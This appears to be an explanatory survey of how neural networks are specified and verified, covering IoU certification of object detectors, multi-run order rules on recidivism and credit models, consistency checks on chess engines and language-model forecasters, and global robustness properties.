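Suppose a detector places a box 10 pixels too far to the right. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, the two boxes share 3,600 pixels and together cover 4,400, so the IoU is 0.82. If the object is further away and its box is only 20 by 8, the boxes share 80 pixels and cover 240, so the IoU is 0.33. With t = 0.5, the same error passes for the near object and fails for the distant one. In general, a sideways error of d pixels on a box of width w gives an IoU of (w − d)/(w + d), so a threshold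 of 0.5 allows an error of up to a third of the width.

If the transformation moves the object, the checker has to move the true box too. For example, when a rectangular object of 100 by 40 pixels is rotated by 10 degrees, it needs an upright box of about 105 by 57. The IoU of that box with the old one is 0.67, so a checker that kept the old box and set t = 0.7 would fail a perfect detector. Changes to brightness, contrast and noise don't have this problem because they don't move objects.

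### Proving that the overlap stays high

Two years before Super-DeepG, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, worked out how to prove an IoU property for runway detection. Their method is called IBP IoU, and also VerifIoU. For a photograph x of one runway whose true box is g, the detector is stable at threshold t if:

for all c in C, IoU(b(T(x; c)), g) ≥ t,

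where b gives the detector's most confident box. The checker compares this box with the true one, not with the detector's earlier answer.

In the proof, an existing verifier first calculates a range for each of the box's four edges, and IBP IoU then turns those ranges into a lower bound on the IoU. The second step is awkward because verifiers mostly handle linear conditions, whereas IoU multiplies lengths to get areas and then divides one area by another.

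The simplest approach is to bound each arithmetic operation in turn. Suppose the true box is 100 by 40, and the verifier has shown that each edge of the predicted box is within 4 pixels of its correct position. The overlap is smallest when all four edges are 4 pixels too far in, which leaves 92 × 32 = 2,944 pixels. The predicted box is largest when all four are 4 pixels too far out, which gives 108 × 48 = 5,184. Together, these extremes give:

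2,944 / (4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944) = 0.47.

This value is too low to prove stability at t = 0.5, but no single box has its edges both too far in and too far out.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the contradiction by bounding IoU as a single function. They show that IoU rises whenever one edge moves towards its correct position, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU must therefore occur with every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. In the example, the box with every edge at its innermost position has the lowest IoU, 2,944/4,000 or about 0.74, so the property holds.

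(The paper's formula for the simple approach adds the overlap in the denominator instead of subtracting it. With that formula, the lower bound could never exceed one third and nothing would pass at t = 0.5. The published rates are much higher, so the program presumably subtracts.)

The main tests used synthetic pictures of Reykjavik's airport from 0.6 to 2 kilometres away. The table gives the certified rates at t = 0.5, using the tightest of the three verifiers the team tried for the first step.

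| Change to the image | Limit | Each operation bounded | Whole function bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

Bounding the whole function took slightly longer, but the extra time was negligible compared with the time taken by the first step. The quality of the first step matters just as much. With a looser verifier in that step, the rate for the weakest noise fell from 97.2 to 8.3 per cent.

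These changes to the image are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a noise limit of 0.0004 is a tenth of one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph, and a brightness change of 0.008 is two levels. The rows also don't all cover the same images. The paper describes 40 runway pictures, but the percentages for noise and brightness are consistent with a total of 36 images, and those for contrast with 97.

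Cohen and colleagues also tracked the lower bound on IoU along one landing approach to the runway. It was worst when the aircraft was far away, where a brightness change of 0.002 lowered it to 0.34. They attribute this to a flaw in their small test network. The use of IoU probably contributes too, since a one-pixel error lowers IoU much more for a small box, and the true boxes ranged in area from 706 pixels down to 70. The actual overlap may be higher than 0.34, since that figure is only a lower bound.

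### Detectors that choose among many boxes

The networks in those tests returned four numbers, so there were no candidate boxes to choose among. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the well-known detectors SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. These predict how far to move and stretch preset "anchor" boxes, so a verifier obtains ranges for a box's centre, width and height instead of its edges.

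Converting those ranges to edges loses information. Suppose that, for the same 100 by 40 object, the centre is off by at most 2 pixels in each direction, and the width and height are each off by at most 4. Each edge is then off by at most 4 pixels, as before, and the edge ranges alone give a lower bound of 0.74. That bound comes from a box with all four edges 4 pixels too far in. Such a box would be 8 pixels too narrow, but the width can be off by at most 4. The true minimum is 0.86. IoUCert finds the minimum exactly by checking at most 169 candidate boxes.

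The confidence scores also have ranges, so the verifier may be unable to determine which box will score highest. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could have the higher score. IoUCert certifies the image only if every box that could score highest has the right class and enough overlap.

Brückner and colleagues show a violation in which a perturbation reduced the IoU of YOLOv3's runway box from 0.89 to 0.11. To keep the proofs manageable, they replaced one kind of layer with a simpler kind and used 50 images from each dataset. They considered only images with a single object and left the interactions between boxes during NMS for later work.

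### Three definitions of a violation

A low IoU is only one way to define a detector's failure. Three published properties use different rules:

- *Overlap rule:* the most confident box must have an IoU of at least t with the true box. This is the rule in IBP IoU.
- *Same-box rule:* a particular box must keep its class and a confidence above some threshold. Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, use this rule for an underwater vehicle that finds harbour walls by sonar.
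- *Any-box rule:* at least one box must still detect the object with enough confidence. Kaulen and colleagues describe this rule for the YOLO benchmark in the 2025 verification competition.

An invented example shows how they can disagree. A car's true box runs from 0 to 100 pixels across the picture. The network proposes two boxes, A and B, with the same top and bottom edges as the true box, so only their horizontal positions matter. The confidence threshold and t are both 0.5. The competition's description doesn't specify how close a box must be to count as detecting the object, so the any-box rule here requires the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

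| Photograph | Box A | Box B | Overlap rule | Same-box rule for A | Any-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | car, 0.90, at 0–100 | car, 0.60, at 20–120 | true | true | true |
| Darker | car, 0.30, at 0–100 | car, 0.70, at 20–120 | true | false | true |
| Noisier | car, 0.90, at 50–150 | car, 0.60, at 20–120 | false | true | true |
| Foggier | truck, 0.90, at 0–100 | car, 0.40, at 20–120 | true | false | false |

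In the darker photograph, box B replaces box A. This violates the same-box rule but is probably harmless, because the detector still finds the car, with an IoU of 0.67. In the noisier photograph, box A shifts halfway off the car and its IoU drops to 0.33, but the same-box rule still passes because it doesn't check position. In the foggier photograph, the detector labels the car as a truck, and the overlap rule passes because it doesn't check the class. Leaving out the class was reasonable for IBP IoU because its detectors detected only one kind of object.

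Another weakness of the same-box rule is that it covers only boxes that the detector returns on the unaltered image. In the sonar study, Aubard and colleagues let noise change each pixel by up to a fraction ε of its value, and searched for violations for up to two minutes at each noise level. They then retrained the detector on the violations they had found. The median noise level needed to cause a violation rose from 0.73 to 1.37 per cent. On clean sonar images, however, true detections fell from 82 to 54 per cent, and the number of false boxes fell from 76 to 15. The test leaves out any wall that the retrained detector no longer finds on the clean image, so some of the apparent gain in robustness may come from losing the weakest detections.

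The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLOv2, far smaller than full-size detectors, that takes images 52 pixels square and proposes 845 boxes for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the benchmark kept the same property in 2026 and moved into the main track, with 72 cases and time limits averaging five minutes per case.

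### Duplicates and false boxes

The competition applies the any-box rule to the network's raw output, before NMS. This can make a detector look safer than it is. The noisier photograph passes the any-box rule because of box B. But A and B have an IoU of 0.54, so if NMS treats boxes with an IoU of 0.5 or more as duplicates, it keeps the more confident box A and deletes B. The rest of the car's software then receives only box A, which is badly placed.

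*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule after NMS instead. At least one surviving box must have the right class and enough overlap with the true box. To show this, the method looks for a box that stays correct across the range of possible outputs and that no badly placed box of the same class can delete.

They note that even a basic calculation of bounds for a YOLO network with colour images 640 pixels square could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. They instead estimate the range of outputs by running the detector on randomly perturbed images. This gives a statistical certificate, not a proof, that the detector still finds the object in at least a chosen share of the perturbed images, with a chosen confidence. Their formula requires just under 2,000 runs to estimate the range for a share of 99 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, however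 large the image. An attacker could still design a perturbation that makes the detector miss the object, because random sampling is very unlikely to produce that perturbation.

All these rules concern objects that the detector loses or misplaces. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that make objects vanish, change their labels or fabricate them. A fabricated pedestrian could make a car brake suddenly on a motorway, yet the same-box and any-box rules permit any number of false boxes. A detector that covered every picture with boxes of every class and size would always satisfy the any-box rule on the raw output. The overlap rule catches a false box only if it becomes the most confident one.

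Brückner and colleagues define a correct output as exactly one box, which excludes false ones, but their verification assumes that the last step keeps only the most confident box. With several objects, a checker could require every true object to have a matching box and every box to have a matching object. This check can still accept a wrong output when the IoU threshold t is 0.5. If two cars of the same size are parked side by side with their boxes touching, a single box around both has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with each, so it matches both. The checker should therefore let each box match only one object.

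Averaging scores over objects can hide a missed object. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) scores each true object by the IoU of the best predicted box of the same class, or zero if there is none, and averages the scores. The average is useful for guiding a search because it shows how close the detector is to failing. It would be risky as a pass mark, because a detector that scores 0.9 on three objects and misses a fourth still averages 0.675.

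Proofs that cover all these failures are still far off. Lébé and colleagues say certified defences for detectors are at an early stage, and attribute the difficulty to NMS, IoU and the prediction of box positions. Their detector limits how fast its class scores can change with the input, but does not constrain the part that predicts box positions. When they trained it on attacked images, it scored up to 15 points higher than a similarly trained standard detector on kinds of attack that neither had seen.

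### Who should set the threshold?

Cohen and colleagues used t = 0.5 because it is the standard value. They end by asking, without answering, at what distance a runway detector should be stable and with what threshold.

The right matching threshold t depends on what the aircraft does with the box, so the engineers responsible for the whole landing system are better placed to choose it than the developers of a verifier. They could work backwards from the error that the next component can tolerate, as Ghalan and colleagues did when they derived a steering tolerance from the width of a lane. If that component can tolerate a sideways error of 5 pixels, t is 0.90 for a runway 100 pixels wide and 0.60 for one 20 pixels wide, so no single value suits the whole landing approach. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) similarly converts a limit on the error in a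 box's coordinates into the lowest IoU that an error within that limit can cause.

IoU may be the wrong measure for some systems. One landing system that Cohen and colleagues discuss uses the detector's box to crop the picture, and a second network then finds the runway's four corners in the crop. A box inside the runway's true box with half its area has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box that contains the true box and has twice its area, but only the smaller one cuts off part of the runway. A better checker for this system would require the box to contain the whole runway and would limit how much larger the box may be.

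The crop also affects how the two networks' guarantees combine. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller of two noise limits, 0.0002 for the detector and 0.00000001 for a corner-finding network that other researchers had verified, and call this a naive combination. The second limit applies to noise added to a fixed picture, but a detector that is stable at t = 0.5 can still shift the crop by up to a third of the box's width. A proof for the whole system would have to cover every crop that the detector could produce.

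## Credit, recidivism and forecasting models: rules that compare several runs

A model that screens loan applications takes facts about a person, such as income and years in work, and returns "grant" or "refuse". A bank might require the model to refuse anyone with no income, and one run is enough to show a violation of that rule. The bank might also require that, if the model refuses someone, it refuses the same person on a lower income. Either decision could be right by itself, so showing a violation takes two runs, one at each income.

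*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces NOMOS, Greek for "law", a language for writing such multi-run properties. In formal methods these are called "k-safety properties", where k is the number of runs and is unrelated to the k in top-k safety. Top-k safety and tolerance safety both compare two runs, so they are multi-run properties too. NOMOS can also express rules that relate many runs, and rules that require one output to be at least as high as another.

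### A recidivism rule, line by line

The main example uses the COMPAS data, records of American defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected while investigating a commercial tool for predicting who will re-offend. Christakis and colleagues trained their own models on these records to rate each person's risk as low, medium or high. One of their properties is that a person's predicted risk must not fall when the number of felonies on their record rises. In plain words, the specification reads:

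1. Take a person x from the data.
2. Look up the number of felonies on x's record.
3. Add a random whole number from 1 to 10.
4. Make a copy of x that has the new number of felonies and is otherwise identical.
5. Require the new number to be at most 20, a sensible limit. If it is higher, the pair does not count as a test.
6. Run the model on x and on the copy.
7. Require the copy's rating to be at least as high as x's, where low is 0, medium is 1 and high is 2.

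The transformation T(x; c) adds c felonies to x, C contains the whole numbers from 1 to 10 that keep the total at or below 20, and the checker tests whether f(x) ≤ f(T(x; c)).

Suppose the model rates someone "medium" and we add three felonies. A same-label checker would fail a model that reasonably raised the rating to "high". The order checker accepts "medium" or "high" and fails only "low". This check requires labels that have an order, unlike labels such as "stop sign" and "yield". Its meaning also depends on how the labels are numbered. In another NOMOS example, 0 stands for a positive hotel review and 1 for a negative one, so the same inequality means "no more positive".

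Like the same-label check, the order checker passes a model that always gives the same answer. Because there are only three ratings, it also misses any fall in risk too small to change the rating.

### Digits, reviews and moon landings

For handwritten digits, the specification requires that if the model classifies a blurred digit correctly, it also classifies the sharp original correctly. Unlike top-1 safety, this rule permits mistakes on blurred digits. A similar rule for spoken commands uses white noise instead of blur.

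The hotel reviews have separate sections for what the guest liked and disliked. One specification takes two reviews and appends the complaints from the second to those in the first. The model must not rate the lengthened review as more positive than the original.

The most elaborate example is a simulated moon lander. If the model can land from some starting position, it should also be able to land when the ground is lower, because it has more time. The simulator adds randomness whenever an engine fires, so one game at each ground height would be weak evidence. The specification requires at least as many successful landings in ten games with the lower ground as in ten with the original ground. Each of these 20 runs calls the model at every step of the descent.

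Each pair of games uses the same random seed to try to prevent chance from making the easier game harder. This control is imperfect because once the two landers fire their engines at different moments, the same random numbers affect different parts of the descent. A lander that succeeds eight times on high ground and seven times on low ground violates the property, but the difference could still be due to chance.

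### From specification to test program

NOMOS translates each specification into a Python program that tests the model. For the felony rule, the program draws a random person from the test data and makes the altered copy. If the copy exceeds the limit of 20, the program discards the pair and draws again. Otherwise it runs the model on both records and saves the pair if the rating fell. It also removes duplicates, so each violation counts once. The generated programs were five to six times as long as the specifications.

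The program only samples pairs of people. The specifications could in principle also be given to a verifier, which would have to cover every pair.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties and ran 5,000 tests of each, then repeated this with ten random seeds. For the COMPAS data and a set of German credit records, they tested a neural network and a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. They found violations of 24 properties. The table gives the average number of distinct violations over the ten seeds. The last column divides that average by the number of tests. The share of tests that found a violation is at least this high, because the count leaves out duplicates.

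| Data | Model | Properties | Violated | Distinct violations | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | network | 12 | 7 | 960 | 1.6% |
| COMPAS | tree | 12 | 6 | 295 | 0.5% |
| German credit | network | 10 | 6 | 295 | 0.6% |
| German credit | tree | 10 | 6 | 287 | 0.6% |
| Handwritten digits | network | 1 | 1 | 22 | 0.4% |
| Spoken commands | network | 1 | 1 | 14 | 0.3% |
| Hotel reviews | network | 4 | 4 | 3,288 | 16% |
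| Moon lander | network | 2 | 2 | 3,459 | 35% |

In the 2023 version of the paper, Christakis and colleagues added a simulated two-legged robot that must cross rough ground. The robot violated both of its properties, bringing the total to 26 violated properties out of 32.

They also tried using violations to train better landers. The modified training tested the lander at regular intervals and started some later practice games from positions that had produced violations. They trained ten landers this way and ten in the ordinary way, saving many versions of each. The versions with the fewest violations averaged 10.9 violations with the modified training and 16.7 without it. Those from the modified training also had a higher average score, 193 compared with 177, but even the best of them had two violations.

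### The same rule read backwards

The COMPAS properties come in pairs. One requires that adding felonies not lower the risk, and its partner requires that removing felonies not raise it. The table shows the average number of violations for each.

| Item on the record | Network, added | Network, removed | Tree, added | Tree, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
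| Prior offences | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Marked as recidivist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked as violent recidivist | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The network and the tree had almost the same accuracy, 74 and 72 per cent, but only the network violated the rules on misdemeanours. The tree often violated the rules on prior offences, which the network hardly ever did.

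The zeros are easy to misread, because the two rules in a pair are equivalent. If marking someone as a violent recidivist lowers their predicted risk, then removing the mark raises it again, so the same two records violate both rules. The counts differ only because each test starts with a real record and alters it to make the second. For instance, few real records may have felonies to remove.

Six of the 30 properties had no violations in either model. For two of them, removing felonies and removing the violent-recidivist mark, Christakis and colleagues suggest that the training data was enough to teach the models the rule. But swapping the two records in a violation of a partner rule gives a violation of one of these two, provided that the constructed records count as possible inputs. The other four properties, which concern the recidivist mark and the size of loan instalments relative to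 income, held because the models almost never used those features, so changing them rarely affected the output.

### Who decides the order?

Few people would dispute that a sharp digit is easier to read than a blurred one, but the rules about people are more open to argument. For example, Christakis and colleagues require that a promotion never make a person less likely to get credit, and that asking for a larger loan never make them more likely to get it. They let users write the properties that matter in their own setting.

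Such a rule may not hold in the real world. For example, people with two convictions might re-offend less often than people with one, because courts send them to a treatment programme after the second. An accurate model would then predict a lower risk for people with two convictions, which violates the rule. Christakis and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate model could violate a property that a less accurate one satisfies.

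A court might still want the rule, on the principle that nobody should get a better rating for having committed another crime. The specification then expresses a policy, and the court has to accept some loss of accuracy to enforce it. Counting violations doesn't show whether the policy is worth that loss.

Some fairness rules also compare two runs but require the outputs to be equal rather than ordered. For example, changing only a defendant's race should not change their predicted risk. None of the 30 properties tests this. A model that never receives race as an input would pass automatically, just as the models passed the rules about features they ignored. But other facts on the record, such as an address, could still act as proxies for race.

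### Checking answers that nobody can grade

Rules that compare several runs are most useful when no one knows the right output. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use metamorphic relations that the true answers must obey. If a model's outputs break one of these relations, at least one output must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

The clearest case is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It scores each position from −1, a certain loss for the player about to move, to 1, a certain win. People can't say whether 0.3 is the right score for a complicated position, but they can say when two scores should match. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the score. Swapping the two sides' pieces also gives an equivalent position. If a player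 has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. The next score is from the opponent's point of view, so it should be the negative of the first, much as a steering angle should change sign when the road is mirrored.

The table gives the share of positions where two scores that should agree differed by more than the stated amount. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 positions for the first rule and 400,000 for each of the others.

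| Change to the position | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small changes in the estimated chance of winning after a recommended move are normal, because the outcome becomes more certain as the game goes on, but large changes are errors. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning, then 0 after the move it recommended.

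Giving Leela eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The failures were also easier to find than the table suggests. With a stronger setting of Leela, random sampling of rotated and reflected boards found differences above 0.5 in 0.05 per cent of positions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined and altered the worst positions found so far, raised the rate to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent.

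Legal decisions are also hard to grade because, if a court keeps a suspect in jail, no one learns whether that person would have offended while free. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to decide on bail for 1,560 people in the COMPAS data, and then made each record better or worse in ten ways. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model switched from refusing bail to granting it when the record was made worse. They also tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a human-rights violation. Rewording the one fact that the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

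### Forecasts as betting odds

Nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known, but its probabilities still have to obey the rules of probability. The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to "the bill will pass" and, asked separately, 0.6 to "the bill will not pass". The sum is 1.1, so at least one forecast is wrong. If the forecaster accepts these probabilities as prices, someone could sell it a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the forecasts fit no probability distribution, so the size of the profit can measure how inconsistent a forecaster is.

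Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on four rules, and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the rule for events and their negations, the share of strong violations was 53 per cent with GPT-3.5-turbo and 11 per cent with GPT-4. On Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, the shares were 69 and 59 per cent. The shares for the two rules are not directly comparable, because the measure for Bayes' rule takes a square root, so any discrepancy above 0.04 counts as strong.

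Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten rules and scored every violation by the profit available from a market that adjusts its prices as bets come in. For an event and its negation with forecasts p and q, the profit is:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation score 0.010, the limit for passing. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1 but score 0.057, because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation rule 58 per cent of the time. It failed 27 per cent of the time on the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies.

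### What recent models still get wrong

Later results depend heavily on how the questions are asked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple rules, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains such as "bitcoin above $220,000" and "bitcoin above $200,000".

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a stricter test. They divided a stock's possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked 15 models, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 events those ranges can form. They then calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked from betting against the forecasts, which accounts for every relation among the 14 probabilities. This profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, an event and its negation give a profit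 of 0.002 if their probabilities sum to 1.004, and 0.199 if they sum to about 1.4.

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to zero. Irrelevant remarks raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. Mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was 70 per cent and expressing optimism had the largest effects, but even mentioning having had coffee that morning made the forecasts significantly less consistent.

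Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a rule that involves an unknown fact. In one question, a newspaper and two other sources have reported on whether a factory will close, and their past records give clues to how careful they are. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be:

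0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's overall answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Of the seven models, Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50 per cent. The models had little trouble with simpler rules, and their probabilities for a complete set of alternatives nearly always summed to almost exactly 1.

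*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, GPT-5.1, with access to web search. The sum of its forecasts for an event and its negation differed from 1 by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). The model's age may explain part of this gap. Another likely cause is that the forecaster searched the web separately for each question, so it could retrieve different articles for an event and for its negation, whereas Potash put all the evidence into every prompt.

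### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question satisfies the negation rule. Paleka and colleagues point out that it also passes two of their other rules, and checking the rest shows that it passes seven of the ten in total. It fails only the rules that multiply probabilities or add up separate parts of an event. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. No one can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, because the forecasts are all consistent with each other.

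Real models show the same gap in milder form. Potash's questions have known answers, so it is possible to measure accuracy separately. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from those implied by its own other answers by 0.08 on average, on a logarithmic scale of odds, but differed from the truth by 0.34. (Some of that error comes from questions that used words such as "usually" in place of numbers.)

Inconsistency is still a useful sign of error. For every model Potash tested, answers that broke the rule by more tended to be further from the truth. More consistent models also tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although inconsistency varied a hundredfold and accuracy very little. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities on one set of questions, but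 on another set, models that followed the negation rule more closely tended to be slightly less accurate. They warn that such correlations arise partly because stronger models are better at both.

Making a model more consistent with one rule doesn't necessarily make it more accurate or more consistent with other rules. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question before answering, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 11 to 3 per cent. But violations rose from 13 to 17 per cent for reworded questions and from 59 to 69 per cent for Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until they satisfy a chosen rule. It became more consistent with that rule, but didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent with the others.

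Yuan and colleagues use an election to show that making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 points. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent is to set both to 45 per cent. If the true chances are 50 and 40 per cent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was correct and the change makes it wrong.

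Even in the second case, the total squared error falls, from 0.040 to 0.025. This always happens when the repair moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent ones, because the truth is consistent and the set of consistent forecasts is convex. But the guarantee covers only the total, so the forecast that someone needs may still get worse.

In practice, such a repair improved accuracy only slightly. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent ones reduced this error by 2.8 per cent. Asking a language model to reconcile them removed every inconsistency but increased the error by 4 per cent. The most accurate method trained a smaller model to revise related forecasts together, using the reasoning GPT-5.1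 had written for each. It reduced the error by 9.3 per cent but left some inconsistencies. Without the written reasoning, the reduction was only 2.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the evidence behind the forecasts rather than from making the numbers agree.

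## Extending a property from one input to all inputs

The felony rule is meant to hold for every defendant, but NOMOS tests it only on people drawn from the data. Similarly, each proof about images covers only a single photograph and its transformed copies. A model in use will mostly receive inputs that nobody has checked. Global safety, as Pei and colleagues define it, would cover those inputs by requiring the model to be locally safe at every input in X, but for some properties no useful model can meet that requirement.

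### Why every input would get the same label

Top-1 safety requires that the label never change under an allowed transformation. Suppose each input in a chain x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is an allowed transformation of the one before. If the model is locally safe at every input in the chain, then f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ). If such chains link every pair of inputs, a model that is locally safe everywhere must return the same label for all inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023) point this out for perturbations of limited size in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*.

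Chains are easy to build. If each step may change every pixel by one brightness level, 255 steps can turn any photograph into any other. Irreversible steps also work. Subtracting 20 from every pixel value, and setting negative results to 0, turns any photograph black within 13 steps. A stop sign and a yield sign must then both share a label with the black image, and therefore with each other.

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits must give an image the same label after any rotation of up to 10 degrees. After 18 rotations of 10 degrees each, a 6 is upside down and looks much like a 9. Local safety at the upright 6 covers only the first rotation. Global safety also applies to each rotated image, so all 19 images must get the same label. A classifier that can tell a 6 from a 9 must therefore violate global safety somewhere, perhaps where the digit lies on its side and neither label is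 clearly right.

The rule would be reasonable if it applied only to upright digits, because the chain would end after one rotation. But restricting it this way would require a formula over pixels that defines "upright digit", which nobody can write.

### Runners-up and running totals

Top-k safety with k above 1 need not force a single label, because it allows the top-ranked label to change. Suppose the classifier ranks 6 first until the digit has turned 90 degrees, and 9 first after that. Top-2 safety still holds for turns of up to 10 degrees if 9 ranks second between 80 and 90 degrees and 6 ranks second between 90 and 100. If three different labels rank first within the allowed turns of one image, k must be at least 3. Every model passes when k equals the number of labels.

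With numerical outputs, the changes add up along the chain. If each step moves the output by at most t, n steps move it by at most nt:

|f(xₙ) − f(x₀)| ≤ nt.

Eighteen steps at t = 0.1 allow the output to change by a total of 1.8. That is nearly the whole range of a steering model with outputs from −1 to 1, so a model can be tolerance safe everywhere and still steer in opposite directions at the start and end of those steps.

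A wide parameter space makes the chains shorter, which can make even tolerance safety too strict. VeriVis allowed brightness changes of up to 100 levels, and three reductions of that size turn any photograph black. If a steering model satisfied tolerance safety for these changes with t = 0.1 at every possible image, its output for any photograph would be within 0.3 of its output for the black image, so its outputs for any two photographs would be within 0.6 of each other. If full lock is 25 degrees each way, the model could use only 15 of the 50 degrees available.

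### Building the property out of small networks

Boetius and Leue show how to state global properties in a form that existing verifiers can handle. They add two auxiliary networks, built by hand rather than trained. One, net_In, generates the related inputs. The other, net_Sat, takes those inputs and the model's outputs and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the outputs are acceptable. Together, the networks serve as the transformation and the four-argument checker.

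One of their robustness properties limits how far the scores can move, and doesn't mention the label. Let x be any input and τ a list of changes, each between −ε and ε:

net_In(x, τ) = (x, x′), where x′ = clip(x + τ)

net_Sat = t − (largest change in any score between x and x′).

Clipping keeps every pixel value within its allowed range. If the scores for two labels go from 2.0 and 1.5 to 1.8 and 1.6, the largest change is 0.2. With t = 0.3, net_Sat returns 0.1 and the pair passes. This is tolerance safety for every score at every input, so it doesn't force a single label. But if no score moves by more than t, a label that leads by more than 2t keeps its lead.

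These formulas can be written as networks because many neurons already compute ReLU(a), which is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The larger of two numbers a and b is ReLU(a − b) + b, and minimums, absolute values and clipping can be built from this. A verifier can therefore treat net_In, two copies of the model and net_Sat as one larger network with a single output. Boetius and Leue prove that this output is never negative if and only if the original model has the property.

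Under the monotonicity property, raising one feature must never raise a given output. For example, a higher income should not raise the predicted risk of default. The generator takes two incomes and uses min and max to put the lower one in the first record and the higher one in the second. The judging network then subtracts the second record's risk from the first's.

As published, this property is far too strong, because the generator lets all the other features differ between the two records. Consider two people with the same income but very different debts. The rule applies to them in both orders, so neither can have a higher risk than the other. The model would have to ignore everything except income. To fix this, the generator should take one record x and a second income u, and copy everything else:

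net_In(x, u) = (x with income min(xᵢ, u), x with income max(xᵢ, u)).

The corrected property is an order rule like those in NOMOS. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how large a network this method can handle.

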